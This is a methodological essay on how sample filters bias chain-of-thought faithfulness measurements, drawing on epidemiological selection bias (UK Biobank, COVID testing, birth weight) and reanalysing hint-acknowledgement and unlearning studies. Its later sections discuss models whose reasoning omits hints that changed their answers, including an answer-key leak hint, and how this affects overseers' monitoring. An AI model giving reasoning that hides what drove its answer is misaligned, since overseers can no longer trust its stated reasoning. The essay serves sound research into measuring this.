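A published faithfulness rate is a prevalence, so selecting on agreement can bias it without a collider if faithfulness scores and agreement are associated, for example through a shared cause such as question difficulty. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and the reasoned and direct answers agree on 90 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. Suppose also that 30% of chains are faithful on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and that faithfulness is independent of agreement within each group. The rate over all items is 90 of 200, or 45%. Keeping only the items where the answers agree leaves 27 faithful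 chains among 90 easy questions and 30 among 50 hard ones, for a rate of 57 of 140, or 41%.

In that example, difficulty affects both faithfulness and agreement, but faithfulness does not affect agreement. The filter keeps too many easy questions, but the rate within each difficulty group is still correct, so a researcher who knew which questions were easy could detect and correct the bias. In the collider example, reliance itself affects which questions are kept, and sorting them by difficulty would not remove that effect.

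### Selection bias without a collider

Selection can also bias an estimate of a causal effect without a collider. Hernán's *Invited Commentary* (2017) shows that this can happen when selection depends on a factor that affects the outcome but is independent of the exposure (the treatment or other cause under study), provided the exposure has some effect.

*Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, which concerns studies that use genetic variants to estimate causes of disease, gives the intuition for selection bias without a collider. An effect may be larger for some people than for others, depending on a third variable called an *effect modifier*. The average effect depends on how common each kind of person is, so it changes if the effect modifier also influences who enters the sample.

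Training for faithfulness could run into this problem. Suppose a training method raises the share of faithful chains from 60% to 80% on the same 100 hard questions and has no effect on the 100 easy ones. The average gain over all 200 questions is 10 percentage points. A researcher who measures it on the 140 questions where the untrained model's answers agreed will find a gain of 10 chains, or about 7 points. That figure is correct for those 140 questions, but it understates the overall gain because the sample contains too few hard questions. No collider is involved, because the researcher chose the questions before training, so training cannot have affected which ones were included.

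Lu and colleagues (2022) classify both mechanisms as selection bias. Type 1 comes from restricting the sample to one level of a collider or of something the collider affects, and type 2 comes from restricting it to one level of an effect modifier. A study can have both. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* quotes their distinction between internal and external validity. An estimate has internal validity if it equals the true effect in the study sample, and external validity if the true effect in the sample equals the true effect in the target population.

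The estimate in the training example has internal validity but not external validity. If the researcher instead filtered the questions separately for each version of the model, keeping those where that version's reasoned and direct answers agreed, training could change which questions passed. The resulting type 1 bias might make the estimate wrong even for the questions in the sample.

Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, defines selection bias more broadly, including every case that counts as bias under the collider-based definition. These definitions don't quite fit a single faithfulness rate, which is not an effect or an association between an exposure and an outcome, so the older, descriptive meaning of selection bias is the relevant one.

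### When the agreement filter does no harm

The filter does not bias claims that describe only the agreeing questions and draw no causal conclusions. Whether it biases claims about all questions depends on the probabilities of agreement. The next table varies these probabilities for the same 4,000 questions, with *R* and *S* independent and each true for half of them. The first row repeats the original example.

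| Chance of agreement: *R* and *S* / *R* only / *S* only / neither | Reliance among agreeing questions | *S* where the model relies on the chain | *S* where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 30% / 95% / 90% | 40% | 76% | 51% |
| 60% / 30% / 90% / 45% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| 95% / 55% / 60% / 90% | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 95% / 30% / 95% / 30% | 50% | 76% | 76% |

In the second row, reliance reduces the chance of agreement by a third whether or not the model can solve the question silently. The rate is as wrong as in the original example, but the filter creates no link between *R* and *S*. Hernán and colleagues describe this special case, in which each of two causes multiplies the probability of selection by a factor that doesn't depend on the other. They add that the two causes must then be linked among the excluded cases. The third row shows the reverse, a correct rate with a false association.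 A researcher who confirmed that the filter left the average rate unchanged could therefore still be misled about associations among the cases it kept.

The rate of reliance and its relation to *S* are both correct only in the last row, where agreement depends on *S* alone. This case seems unlikely in practice, because a model that ignores its chain and cannot solve the question silently would have to change its answer as often as a model that follows its chain. A model that ignores its chain will usually give the same answer with and without it, especially under greedy decoding. Random guessing among many options could bring the two chances of agreement closer together.

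A high agreement rate limits bias in the faithfulness rate more than it limits bias in associations. Suppose the answers agree on 91% of the 4,000 questions, the highest share inferred from Tutek and colleagues' results, and all 360 removed questions are ones where the model relied on its chain and needed it. The share of questions where the model relied on its chain would fall only from 50% to 45%. But among the remaining questions, *S* would hold for 61% of those where the model relied on its chain and 50% of the others.

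Experiments that intervene only after selection are much safer. Hernán and colleagues note that volunteering causes no such bias in a trial that randomizes people after they agree to take part, because the treatment cannot have influenced who volunteered. Similarly, a researcher can fix a list of agreeing questions and then apply two procedures to each. Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared the effects of unlearning real steps and unrelated sentences. They altered the model after it had given its original answers, so an agreement filter on those answers could not have created the difference they found. The difference could still be larger or smaller on the questions that such a filter removes.

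## What epidemiologists have found about restricted samples

Epidemiologists often have to work with restricted samples because they can study only people who go to hospital, take a test or volunteer. They have sometimes compared such a sample with the population it came from and measured how much the two differ.

### People tested for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests were scarce, and researchers could confirm infections only in people who had been tested. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a simplified version of British testing before late April 2020, in which only front-line health workers and people ill enough for hospital got tests.

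Suppose infection makes 20% of health workers severely ill but only 10% of other people. Of 1,000 infected health workers, all get tested, and 200 are severely ill. Of 9,000 other infected people, only the 900 who are severely ill get tested. Among those tested, 20% of the health workers and 100% of the others are severely ill, so health work seems to protect against severe illness when it actually doubles the risk.

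Griffith and colleagues examined how selective COVID-19 testing was in UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers. At the time, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had test data. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, after allowing for the number of comparisons. They included frailty, medication, diet and local air pollution. If infection was more or less common among the tested participants than among the rest, any of the 811 could appear linked to infection without affecting it. These associations don't show that any particular published link was false.

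Results for ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, changed with the sample. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people on these drugs were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection, even after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller release of the data, the odds ratio was above 4. Among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs seemed mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation. People on the drugs had reason to worry about COVID-19 and may have been keener to use the app, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to remember to report.

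A hospital study also suggested that smoking protected people from infection. About 5% of its patients smoked, compared with 27% of the general population. Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking had no effect on infection, then varied how strongly infection influenced who entered the sample. In 40% of the settings they tried, selection alone produced a false association of at least twofold, in either direction. That percentage depends on the settings they chose, so it isn't the probability that the hospital result was wrong.

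### Smoking and low birth weight

About sixty years ago, the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy found that low-birth-weight babies were less likely to die soon after birth if their mothers smoked. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reversed above about 3,000 grams, and among all babies, death rates were higher when the mother smoked. The finding for small babies still led some people to doubt that smoking in pregnancy was harmful. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* credits Hernández-Díaz and colleagues (2006) with showing that collider bias could explain the finding.

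*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an intuitive account by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Smoking makes babies smaller, but so do malnutrition and birth defects, which are much more dangerous. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking probably explains its size. If she didn't, there must be another cause, which may be one of the more dangerous ones.

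In an invented example, 10,000 mothers smoke and 10,000 do not. In each group, 100 babies have a serious birth defect. All 100 have a low birth weight, and 20 die. Among the other 9,900 babies in each group, smoking raises the risk of death from 1% to 2% and the number with a low birth weight from 300 to 900.

| Deaths | Mother smokes | Mother does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Low birth weight | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 23 of 400 (5.8%) |
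| Higher birth weight | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) | 96 of 9,600 (1.0%) |
| All babies | 218 of 10,000 (2.2%) | 119 of 10,000 (1.2%) |

Smoking protects no baby in this example, yet a researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that it saves lives.

Some specialists prefer another explanation. Similar reversals appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, or older mothers with younger ones, and when they sort babies by length of pregnancy instead of weight. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* discusses an approach that removes the paradox by dividing the deaths in a given week of pregnancy by all the fetuses still in the womb, since any of them could have died, rather than by the births in that week. The choice of denominator resembles the choice between a filtered rate and an all-items rate. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover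 Paradox?* (2025) continues the debate for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

### Volunteers in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is an unusually well documented restricted sample. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, report that UK Biobank invited 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 and that 503,317 (5.45%) joined. Participation was higher among older people (about 9% of those aged 60 or over and 3% of those in their early forties) and in less deprived areas (8.3% in the least deprived and 3.1% in the most deprived).

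Fry and colleagues compared the volunteers with the Health Survey for England, which draws a random sample of households. The figures are for people aged 45 to 54.

| | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Men who smoke | 15% | 22% |
| Women who smoke | 11% | 20% |
| Men with obesity | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Women with obesity | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Men reporting cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% |
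| Women reporting cardiovascular disease | 2.4% | 10.3% |

At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. Prostate cancer was more common among the volunteers, perhaps because health-conscious men are more likely to get screened. So a sample of unusually healthy people can overstate or understate the rate of a disease. Fry and colleagues also note that the two studies asked some questions differently, which could explain some of the differences.

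Epidemiologists concluded that UK Biobank is unsuitable for estimating how common a disease is, but that the associations it shows between exposures and diseases apply to other populations. Later researchers tested the second claim by giving more weight to volunteers from groups that seldom joined.

In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared UK Biobank volunteers with people in a 2011 census sample who were of eligible age and lived near an assessment centre. In the census group, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers. Weighting raised the volunteers' figure to 8.5%.

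All 21 associations examined differed between the volunteers and the census. People in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work in the census, but only 30 points less likely among the volunteers. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely among the volunteers, presumably because older people in poor health were less likely to volunteer.

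Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables. That figure overstates how well the method works, because van Alten and colleagues built the weights from the same variables. When they built the weights without the two variables in each association, weighting removed about 69% of the bias. Weighting also made the estimates less precise. After weighting, the 491,268 volunteers in the analysis provided about as much information as a random sample of 157,000.

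Earlier studies had been more reassuring. Batty and colleagues compared risk factors for death in UK Biobank with those in general-population studies and concluded that volunteer bias mattered little. According to *Exploring health in the UK Biobank*, a comparison with 18 studies that had conventional response rates found associations in the same direction but of different sizes. Van Alten and colleagues also found that weighting usually made little difference to associations with death, except for physical inactivity. Before weighting, inactive people died at 1.34 times the rate of people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week; after weighting, they died at 2.03 times the rate. Evidence that selection has little effect on some associations is therefore weak evidence about others, even in the same sample.

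Genetic results from UK Biobank are similarly mixed. In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) built weights from 14 variables and used them to repeat the genetic analysis of 19 traits. Heritability, the share of a trait's variation due to genetic differences, changed by at most 5 percentage points. Genetic correlations, which measure how far two traits share genetic influences, changed by 0.07 on average, but the one between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31. Only 5 of the 153 correlations changed by a statistically significant amount, and none of those changed sign.

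Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, used the census weights instead. The estimated effects of known genetic variants grew by 11% for years of education, 18% for weekly alcoholic drinks and 2% for height, and shrank by 16% for breast cancer. Schoeler and colleagues, by contrast, found that effects shrank more often than they grew.

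Van Alten and colleagues attribute the difference to their weights, since 95% of households answered the census and only 68% of people took part in the health survey that Schoeler and colleagues used. The choice of variants may also have contributed. Schoeler and colleagues looked at variants that had stood out in UK Biobank itself, and luck tends to exaggerate the effects of such variants, so a second estimate will often be smaller. Van Alten and colleagues took variants that had stood out in other samples. The two corrections of the same sample thus disagreed about the usual direction of the bias, although both groups had half a million records and detailed knowledge of who had joined.

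### The dispute over representative samples

Fry and colleagues' confidence in associations drew on *Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013), which argued that a representative sample may be essential for opinion polls and public-health work but is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study. Rothman and colleagues pointed out that immunologists who experiment on hamsters deliberately choose very unrepresentative ones. In their view, scientists seek general statements about nature and reach them by controlling for confounding variables (other factors that could explain an association), whereas a representative sample supports only statements about a particular population.

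Restricting a sample can help researchers study causes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an inserted mistake affects long chains of thought more than short ones, but only 5% of the chains in a test set are long. A random sample of 200 chains would contain about 10 long ones, too few for a useful comparison. A sample of 100 long and 100 short chains would be unrepresentative but much more informative.

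Most of the published replies agreed with Rothman and colleagues about studies of causes, but did not extend the argument to studies of how common something is. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, observed that doctors apply trial results to patients quite unlike those in the trial, and that geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to humans. He added that representativeness is critical when a study aims "to measure the frequency of something". Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, called representativeness an overrated principle, but accepted representative sampling for studies of how common a disease is in a given population. As evidence that associations are robust, they cited a Danish study of pregnant women and their children, in which about 60% of the women invited had joined and associations among the participants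 differed little from those in the population they came from. That participation rate was eleven times UK Biobank's, so the Danish result is only limited evidence that associations in UK Biobank are robust.

In *Perils and potentials of self-selected entry to epidemiological studies and surveys*, a comment on studies that recruit over the internet, Rothman, Hatch and colleagues (2016) later agreed with critics that selection bias may arise, but denied that unrepresentative sampling was the underlying problem. An unrepresentative sample can leave an association intact, as long as selection does not depend on both variables or on causes of both. The census comparisons suggest that volunteer samples often fail to meet that condition.

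Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, argue that Rothman and colleagues conflated two purposes of a sample. One is to estimate the size of an effect in a particular population. The other is to understand how the effect varies with circumstances. The sample with equal numbers of long and short chains serves the second purpose. It would serve the first only if the researcher also knew how common long chains were, and so could weight the two results accordingly.

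A large sample can still give a poor estimate of a frequency if it isn't representative. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a survey of American Facebook users in early 2021 that collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. The survey overestimated the share of people vaccinated by 17 percentage points, while an online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

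On ARC-Challenge, 40% of LLaMA-3-8B's chains pass the unlearning test. This figure is a frequency, so even the strongest opponents of representative sampling would not defend applying it to questions outside the sample. Their argument does support experiments about causes that use only questions where the reasoned and direct answers agree, such as Mitsuhashi and colleagues' comparison of real reasoning steps with unrelated sentences. The researchers wanted to know whether a step's content made a difference, and they could test that on any suitable set of questions.

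### How large collider bias tends to be

Some epidemiologists think their colleagues worry too much about collider bias. They often have in mind the *obesity paradox*, the finding that among people who already have certain diseases, such as diabetes, those with obesity tend to live longer. Collider bias could explain this. In cancer, for example, both obesity and smoking can cause the disease, so patients without obesity are more likely to be smokers, and smoking shortens their lives. But *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* reports a disagreement about the size of the bias. Banack and Kaufman showed that collider bias makes confounding by smoking worse, while Sperrin and colleagues calculated that the bias was too small to explain the paradox.

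*Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the most that collider bias can distort a risk ratio in a case like this. The formula uses two numbers, *c* and *d*, with separate values for patients with and without obesity. For cancer, *c* would measure the strength of the link between smoking and having cancer, and *d* would be the factor by which smoking multiplies the risk of death.

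*Largest distortion* = [*d*₁ × *c*₁ ÷ (*d*₁ + *c*₁ − 1)] × [*d*₀ × *c*₀ ÷ (*d*₀ + *c*₀ − 1)]

If all four numbers are 2, the true and observed risk ratios can differ by a factor of at most 1.8. The limit is 3.2 if all four are 3, and 5.2 if all four are 4. If smoking did not affect the risk of death, both values of *d* would be 1 and there would be no distortion.

Suppose that obesity raises cancer patients' risk of death by 30%, but that patients with obesity appear 30% less likely to die. Collider bias would have to distort the risk ratio by a factor of 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.9. All four numbers in the formula would need to be slightly above 2 even if the bias were as large as the formula allows, and it is usually smaller. A cause as powerful as smoking could meet that requirement, but it is hard to meet, which makes Sperrin and colleagues' doubts easier to understand.

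According to Banack and colleagues, Sander Greenland showed in 2003 that collider bias can be about as large as confounding when both variables of interest affect selection directly. The bias is usually smaller when one or both are linked to selection only through some other cause. When both links are indirect, it is typically under 5%, though it can reach 10% to 25% if the causes are very common or strengthen each other's effects. A rare cause produces little bias even if its effects are strong.

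The agreement filter meets several conditions for a large bias. Reliance on the chain of thought and the ability to answer without it both affect agreement directly. The effect of each depends on the other, and neither is likely to be rare. The modest estimates for obesity therefore give little reason to expect a modest bias in associations among questions where the two answers agree.

The error in a rate measured on a restricted sample also depends on the share of cases excluded, which can be much smaller for a test set than for a volunteer study. If 9.3% of UK Biobank's target population is in poor health and 4.4% of the volunteers are, then about 9.6% of non-volunteers must be, a difference of 5.2 points. Because 94.5% of the people invited did not volunteer, the volunteers' rate is too low by 4.9 points, nearly the whole difference. The agreement filter removed only about 17% of LLaMA-3-8B's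 questions on ARC-Challenge, so the same 5.2-point difference between kept and removed questions would produce an error of 0.9 points.

That comparison holds only if kept and removed questions differ no more than volunteers and non-volunteers do. They may differ much more, because the filter selects on whether the reasoned and direct answers agree, which is closely related to faithfulness.

### A cohort and a test set

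Griffith and colleagues distinguish *nested* from *non-nested* samples. With a nested sample, such as the UK Biobank participants who had COVID-19 tests, the researcher also has data on the larger group the sample came from. With a non-nested sample, such as a set of hospital patients, the researcher has no data on anyone outside it and usually has to make assumptions about how people were selected. Questions that pass an agreement filter are an especially favourable kind of nested sample.

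| | Volunteers in UK Biobank | COVID-19 tests within UK Biobank | Agreement filter on a test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides on inclusion | Each person invited | Testing policy, symptoms and personal choice | A rule that the researcher wrote |
| Known about those left out | Age, sex, area and its level of deprivation | Thousands of traits | The question, the chain, both answers and whether they are right |
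| Outcome for those left out | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Available by running the test, if the test is defined for them |

Missing outcomes are the main obstacle in epidemiology, since nobody can go back and examine the 8.7 million people who did not join UK Biobank. A researcher who has applied the mistake test to 192 chains can apply it to the other 38 with little extra work. The obstacle remains for the unlearning test, because a score has no clear meaning when a question's reasoned and direct answers disagree.

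Griffith and colleagues recommend comparing the sample with the full population on the variables available for both. For a test set, this needs no new data. The comparison below uses counts inferred from Tutek and colleagues' results for Phi-3 on Sports.

| | All 228 questions | 163 agreeing | 65 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer right | 180 (79%) | 127 (78%) | 53 (82%) |
| Direct answer right | 139 (61%) | 127 (78%) | 12 (18%) |

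Griffith and colleagues warn that a sample can match its population on some measures and still be biased. Here, the agreeing questions resemble the whole set in the accuracy of the reasoned answers but not in the accuracy of the direct answers, which is 78% on the agreeing questions and 18% on the excluded ones. A researcher who checked only the reasoned answers would have missed this difference of about 60 percentage points.

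UK Biobank is easier to correct than an agreement-filtered sample in one respect. It recruited few smokers from deprived areas, but weighting can use those few to represent the many who did not take part. Griffith and colleagues list among the method's assumptions that everyone in the target population had some chance of selection. Under greedy decoding, a question whose reasoned and direct answers differ has no chance of passing an agreement filter. Questions of similar difficulty whose answers agree can represent it only if faithfulness doesn't depend on agreement itself, and there are good reasons to think it does.

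Some medical studies now have records for the people they leave out. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* (2026) describes a genetic study whose researchers enrol patients from the University of California, Los Angeles, health system and can compare them with the system's other patients. Participants differed from those patients in how often they used health care and in their social circumstances. Weighting for such differences reproduced more of the genetic associations known from other research but reduced the effective sample size. That is encouraging for researchers with a full test set, who also have detailed records of the cases they exclude.

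However, a test set is itself a selection. Griffith and colleagues point out that the UK Biobank participants with COVID-19 tests had been selected twice, since the volunteers were already unlike the British population. Questions on which the reasoned and direct answers agree have also been selected twice, first by whoever built the test set and then by the agreement filter. Testing the questions that the filter removed undoes only the second selection. Nobody has a complete list of the questions that people ask language models, so a researcher who wants to correct for the first selection is in much the same position as an epidemiologist with a sample of volunteers.

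## Filtering on correct answers and on switching to a hint

Faithfulness studies also use filters other than agreement. Some researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and keep only the cases where the model switches to it. Others keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. Each filter selects different questions, so evidence about one may not apply to another.

Suppose a model answers D, the spa trip, both directly and after reasoning. The question passes an agreement filter, and it also passes a correctness filter because D is right. A researcher then adds "A professor thinks the answer is C" and asks for a new reasoned answer. The question passes a switching filter if the model now answers C and fails if it still answers D.

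| | Agreement filter | Switching filter | Correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers compared | Reasoned and direct | Reasoned without the hint and reasoned with it | Reasoned answer and answer key |
| Keeps the question if | The two are the same | The answer changes to the hinted one | The answer matches the key |
| Typical test | Unlearning a reasoning step | Whether the chain mentions the hint | Editing a step and checking the new answer |
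| Reason for filtering | The test records only direct answers | A hint that changed nothing leaves no influence to mention | The effect of an edit is easier to judge if the model began with the right answer |

### Switching to a planted answer

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied a switching filter in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their main results, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. As Pan and Pan note, these percentages cover only pairs of runs in which adding the hint changed the answer to the hinted one. They don't show how often the answer switched.

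*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* writes the measure out as a formula. In words, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines it as:

*Acknowledgement rate* = switches to the hinted answer in which the chain credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

The rate is defined only if the model switches to a hint at least once. A model that ignored every hint would have no rate, but that would not make its reasoning unfaithful.

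Young repeated the experiment on twelve open models with more explicit hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. This produced the 10,276 switches that Young later analysed with three classifiers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its switches, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the difference comes from the clearer hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. The filter could also have contributed, because the wording of a hint can affect which questions the model changes its answers to.

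A switching filter also gives more weight to hints that cause more switches. A hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key produced 3,232 switches, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of them. A hint presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation produced 650 switches, with the hint acknowledged in 35.5%. Young's overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% counts every switch equally. Averaging the rates for the five kinds of hint gives 63.3%.

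The number of switches also matters when comparing models. Each model received 2,490 hinted questions, and Young lists how many times each one switched. The last column below is calculated from those counts and the acknowledgement rates.

| Model | Switches | Acknowledged, of switches | Unacknowledged switches, of all hinted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 6% |
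| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 17% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 580 | 56.9% | 10% |

When the models followed hints, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged them more reliably than OLMo-3-7B-Think. But Qwen3.5-27B followed hints more than twice as often, so its readers would see more chains of thought that leave out a hint's influence. The last column measures a different quantity from the acknowledgement rate, not a corrected version of it, and that quantity may be closer to what an overseer wants to know.

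### Which questions a hint selects

Whether a model switches to a hinted answer depends partly on how likely it was to give that answer without the hint. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking three small reasoning models the same questions hundreds of times and attributing the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog. When a model gave the hinted answer between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint, the hint multiplied the odds of that answer by roughly the same factor on average.

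Suppose a hint multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by 3. If the model chooses that answer 30% of the time without the hint, it will choose it about 56% of the time with the hint. A researcher who samples one answer under each condition will then see a switch to the hinted answer with probability 0.70 × 0.56, or about 39%. The chance of a switch is 22.5% if the starting probability is 10%, and about 10% if it is 90%. Keeping only the questions with a switch therefore overrepresents those on which the model was undecided.

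Some of those switches have nothing to do with the hint. At a starting probability of 30%, two samples without a hint would show the same change 21% of the time (0.70 × 0.30). More than half of the switches in the example could have happened anyway, so a chain that doesn't mention the hint may still be faithful. Young used greedy decoding, which reduces this problem.

Hints also had a consistently larger effect on some questions than on others. Guo and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 between the effects of the dog's hint and the friend's hint on the same question and suggested answer. A switching filter thus selects questions where hints easily change the answer, and the acknowledgement rate measured on those questions may not apply to the rest.

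Comparing results with a no-hint baseline separates some of these effects. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports this comparison for eleven models. With simple hints, unfaithfulness exceeded the baseline by as little as 3 percentage points, for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, and as much as 38 points, for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, which a model has to decode, most models gave the hinted answer hardly more often than in the baseline, so a switching filter would leave few cases of genuine hint-following to score.

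Some researchers add a correctness condition. *CRoS* (2026) includes in its denominator only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and then switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. This makes it easier to attribute the error to the hint, but it removes every question that was too hard for the model to answer correctly without the hint.

Jia and colleagues checked other measures of faithfulness against questions where a hint changed the model's answer. On such questions in GPQA, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The researchers then looked for measures that ranked the two models in the same order. Because this check uses only switched answers, passing it is little evidence of how a measure performs where the hint had no effect.

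### Three filters in succession

Zaman and Srivastava also applied the unlearning test to chains that had failed the hint test. They kept a question only if the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain contained some text but didn't acknowledge the hint, and its direct answer to the hinted prompt agreed with its reasoned answer.

The next table adds up the counts that Zaman and Srivastava report for three datasets and three kinds of hint.

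| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 9,315 | 9,315 | 9,315 |
| Model switched to the hinted answer | 755 | 2,538 | 4,910 |
| Chain also failed to acknowledge the hint | 745 | 2,503 | 4,570 |
| Direct answer also agreed, and chain had text | 400 | 122 | 3,155 |
| Chain passed the unlearning test | 304 | 94 | 809 |
| Pass rate among eligible chains | 76% | 77% | 26% |

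The two Llama models have almost the same pass rate, but the rates cover very different shares of the chains that failed the hint test. Of those chains, 54% of Llama-3.2-3B's and only 5% of Llama-3-8B's were eligible for the unlearning test.

Most of Llama-3-8B's losses came from chains that were empty or repeated an end marker. A separate test, which didn't require agreement, could use only 273 of the model's 2,503 chains. An empty chain can't mention a hint, so it automatically fails the hint test. The model's high unfaithfulness rate on that test therefore comes largely from cases where it wrote no reasoning to assess.

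One combination, Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA with black squares marking the suggested answer, had no eligible chains. The model switched to the suggested answer on 45 of 500 questions, and none of those 45 chains acknowledged the hint. Only three were usable in the test that didn't require the reasoned and direct answers to agree, and in all three the answers differed.

Under the separate test, a chain counts as faithful if replacing it with an ellipsis changes the answer. All three chains passed. The agreement filter had removed the only three chains in that combination that showed an effect on the answer.

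The same thing may have happened on a larger scale with Llama-3.2-3B, whose chains were all usable in the ellipsis test. Of its 745 chains, 302 passed that test, and the agreement filter removed 345. The two numbers are close within most combinations of dataset and hint. On ARC-Easy with the black squares, for example, 58 chains passed and the filter removed 61. Zaman and Srivastava don't report whether these were the same chains, but the overlap is probably large, since both procedures check whether the answer changes when the model lacks its reasoning.

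Their results support the claim that a chain can omit a hint and still contain information the model uses, but they are weaker evidence about how common this is. Some of Llama-3.2-3B's 76% probably reflects general disturbance to the model, since Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning unrelated sentences also changed many of its answers.

The judge used to detect acknowledgements was also unreliable. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 chains, it detected only 31% of those that acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern held.

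They also sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would acknowledge the hint. With a professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16. They left out questions with fewer than 32 switches among the 128 samples, so this analysis filters more strictly on switching. The measure also rises quickly with *k*. If each chain had an independent 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time.

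*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) replies that even if hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, any notable amount of it is still dangerous. A filtered sample can support that argument, which requires only some genuine cases. But a claim about how common unfaithfulness is depends on which cases are counted in the denominator.

### Keeping only correct answers

Pan and Pan measured most directly how a filter changes a faithfulness rate, although they studied filtering on correctness, not agreement. They first reviewed 18 papers to see which cases each analysis covered. They chose the papers to compare methods, so the review can't show how common each filter is.

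Researchers sometimes used different rules within one paper. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, but they didn't filter by correctness when they compared answers to paired questions. Bogdan and colleagues used only correct chains from MMLU but a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones from MATH, a set of competition problems. Other papers selected correct answers only for training data or for building a benchmark, which doesn't restrict the final score in the same way. Pan and Pan recorded a restriction to agreeing answers in only one of the 18 papers, the one by Tutek and colleagues.

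For their own experiment, Pan and Pan wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with several linked steps. Suppose a problem sets A = 3 + 4 and B = A × 2, then asks for B − 5. They gave the model three versions of each problem, each as a separate task:

- The original, whose answer is 9. This shows whether the model answers correctly.
- A version with one intermediate value changed. If B is now 20, the answer should be 15. Pan and Pan call a right answer here *compliance*, and it serves as their measure of faithfulness.
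- A placebo version with a change that doesn't affect the answer, such as writing 4 + 3 in place of 3 + 4.

Pan and Pan scored compliance on all the questions, including those the model originally got wrong, then applied the correctness filter to see how much the compliance rate changed. They tested the versions of four models that particular services supplied.

| Model | Questions | Original answer right | Compliance, all questions | Compliance, correct answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
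|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

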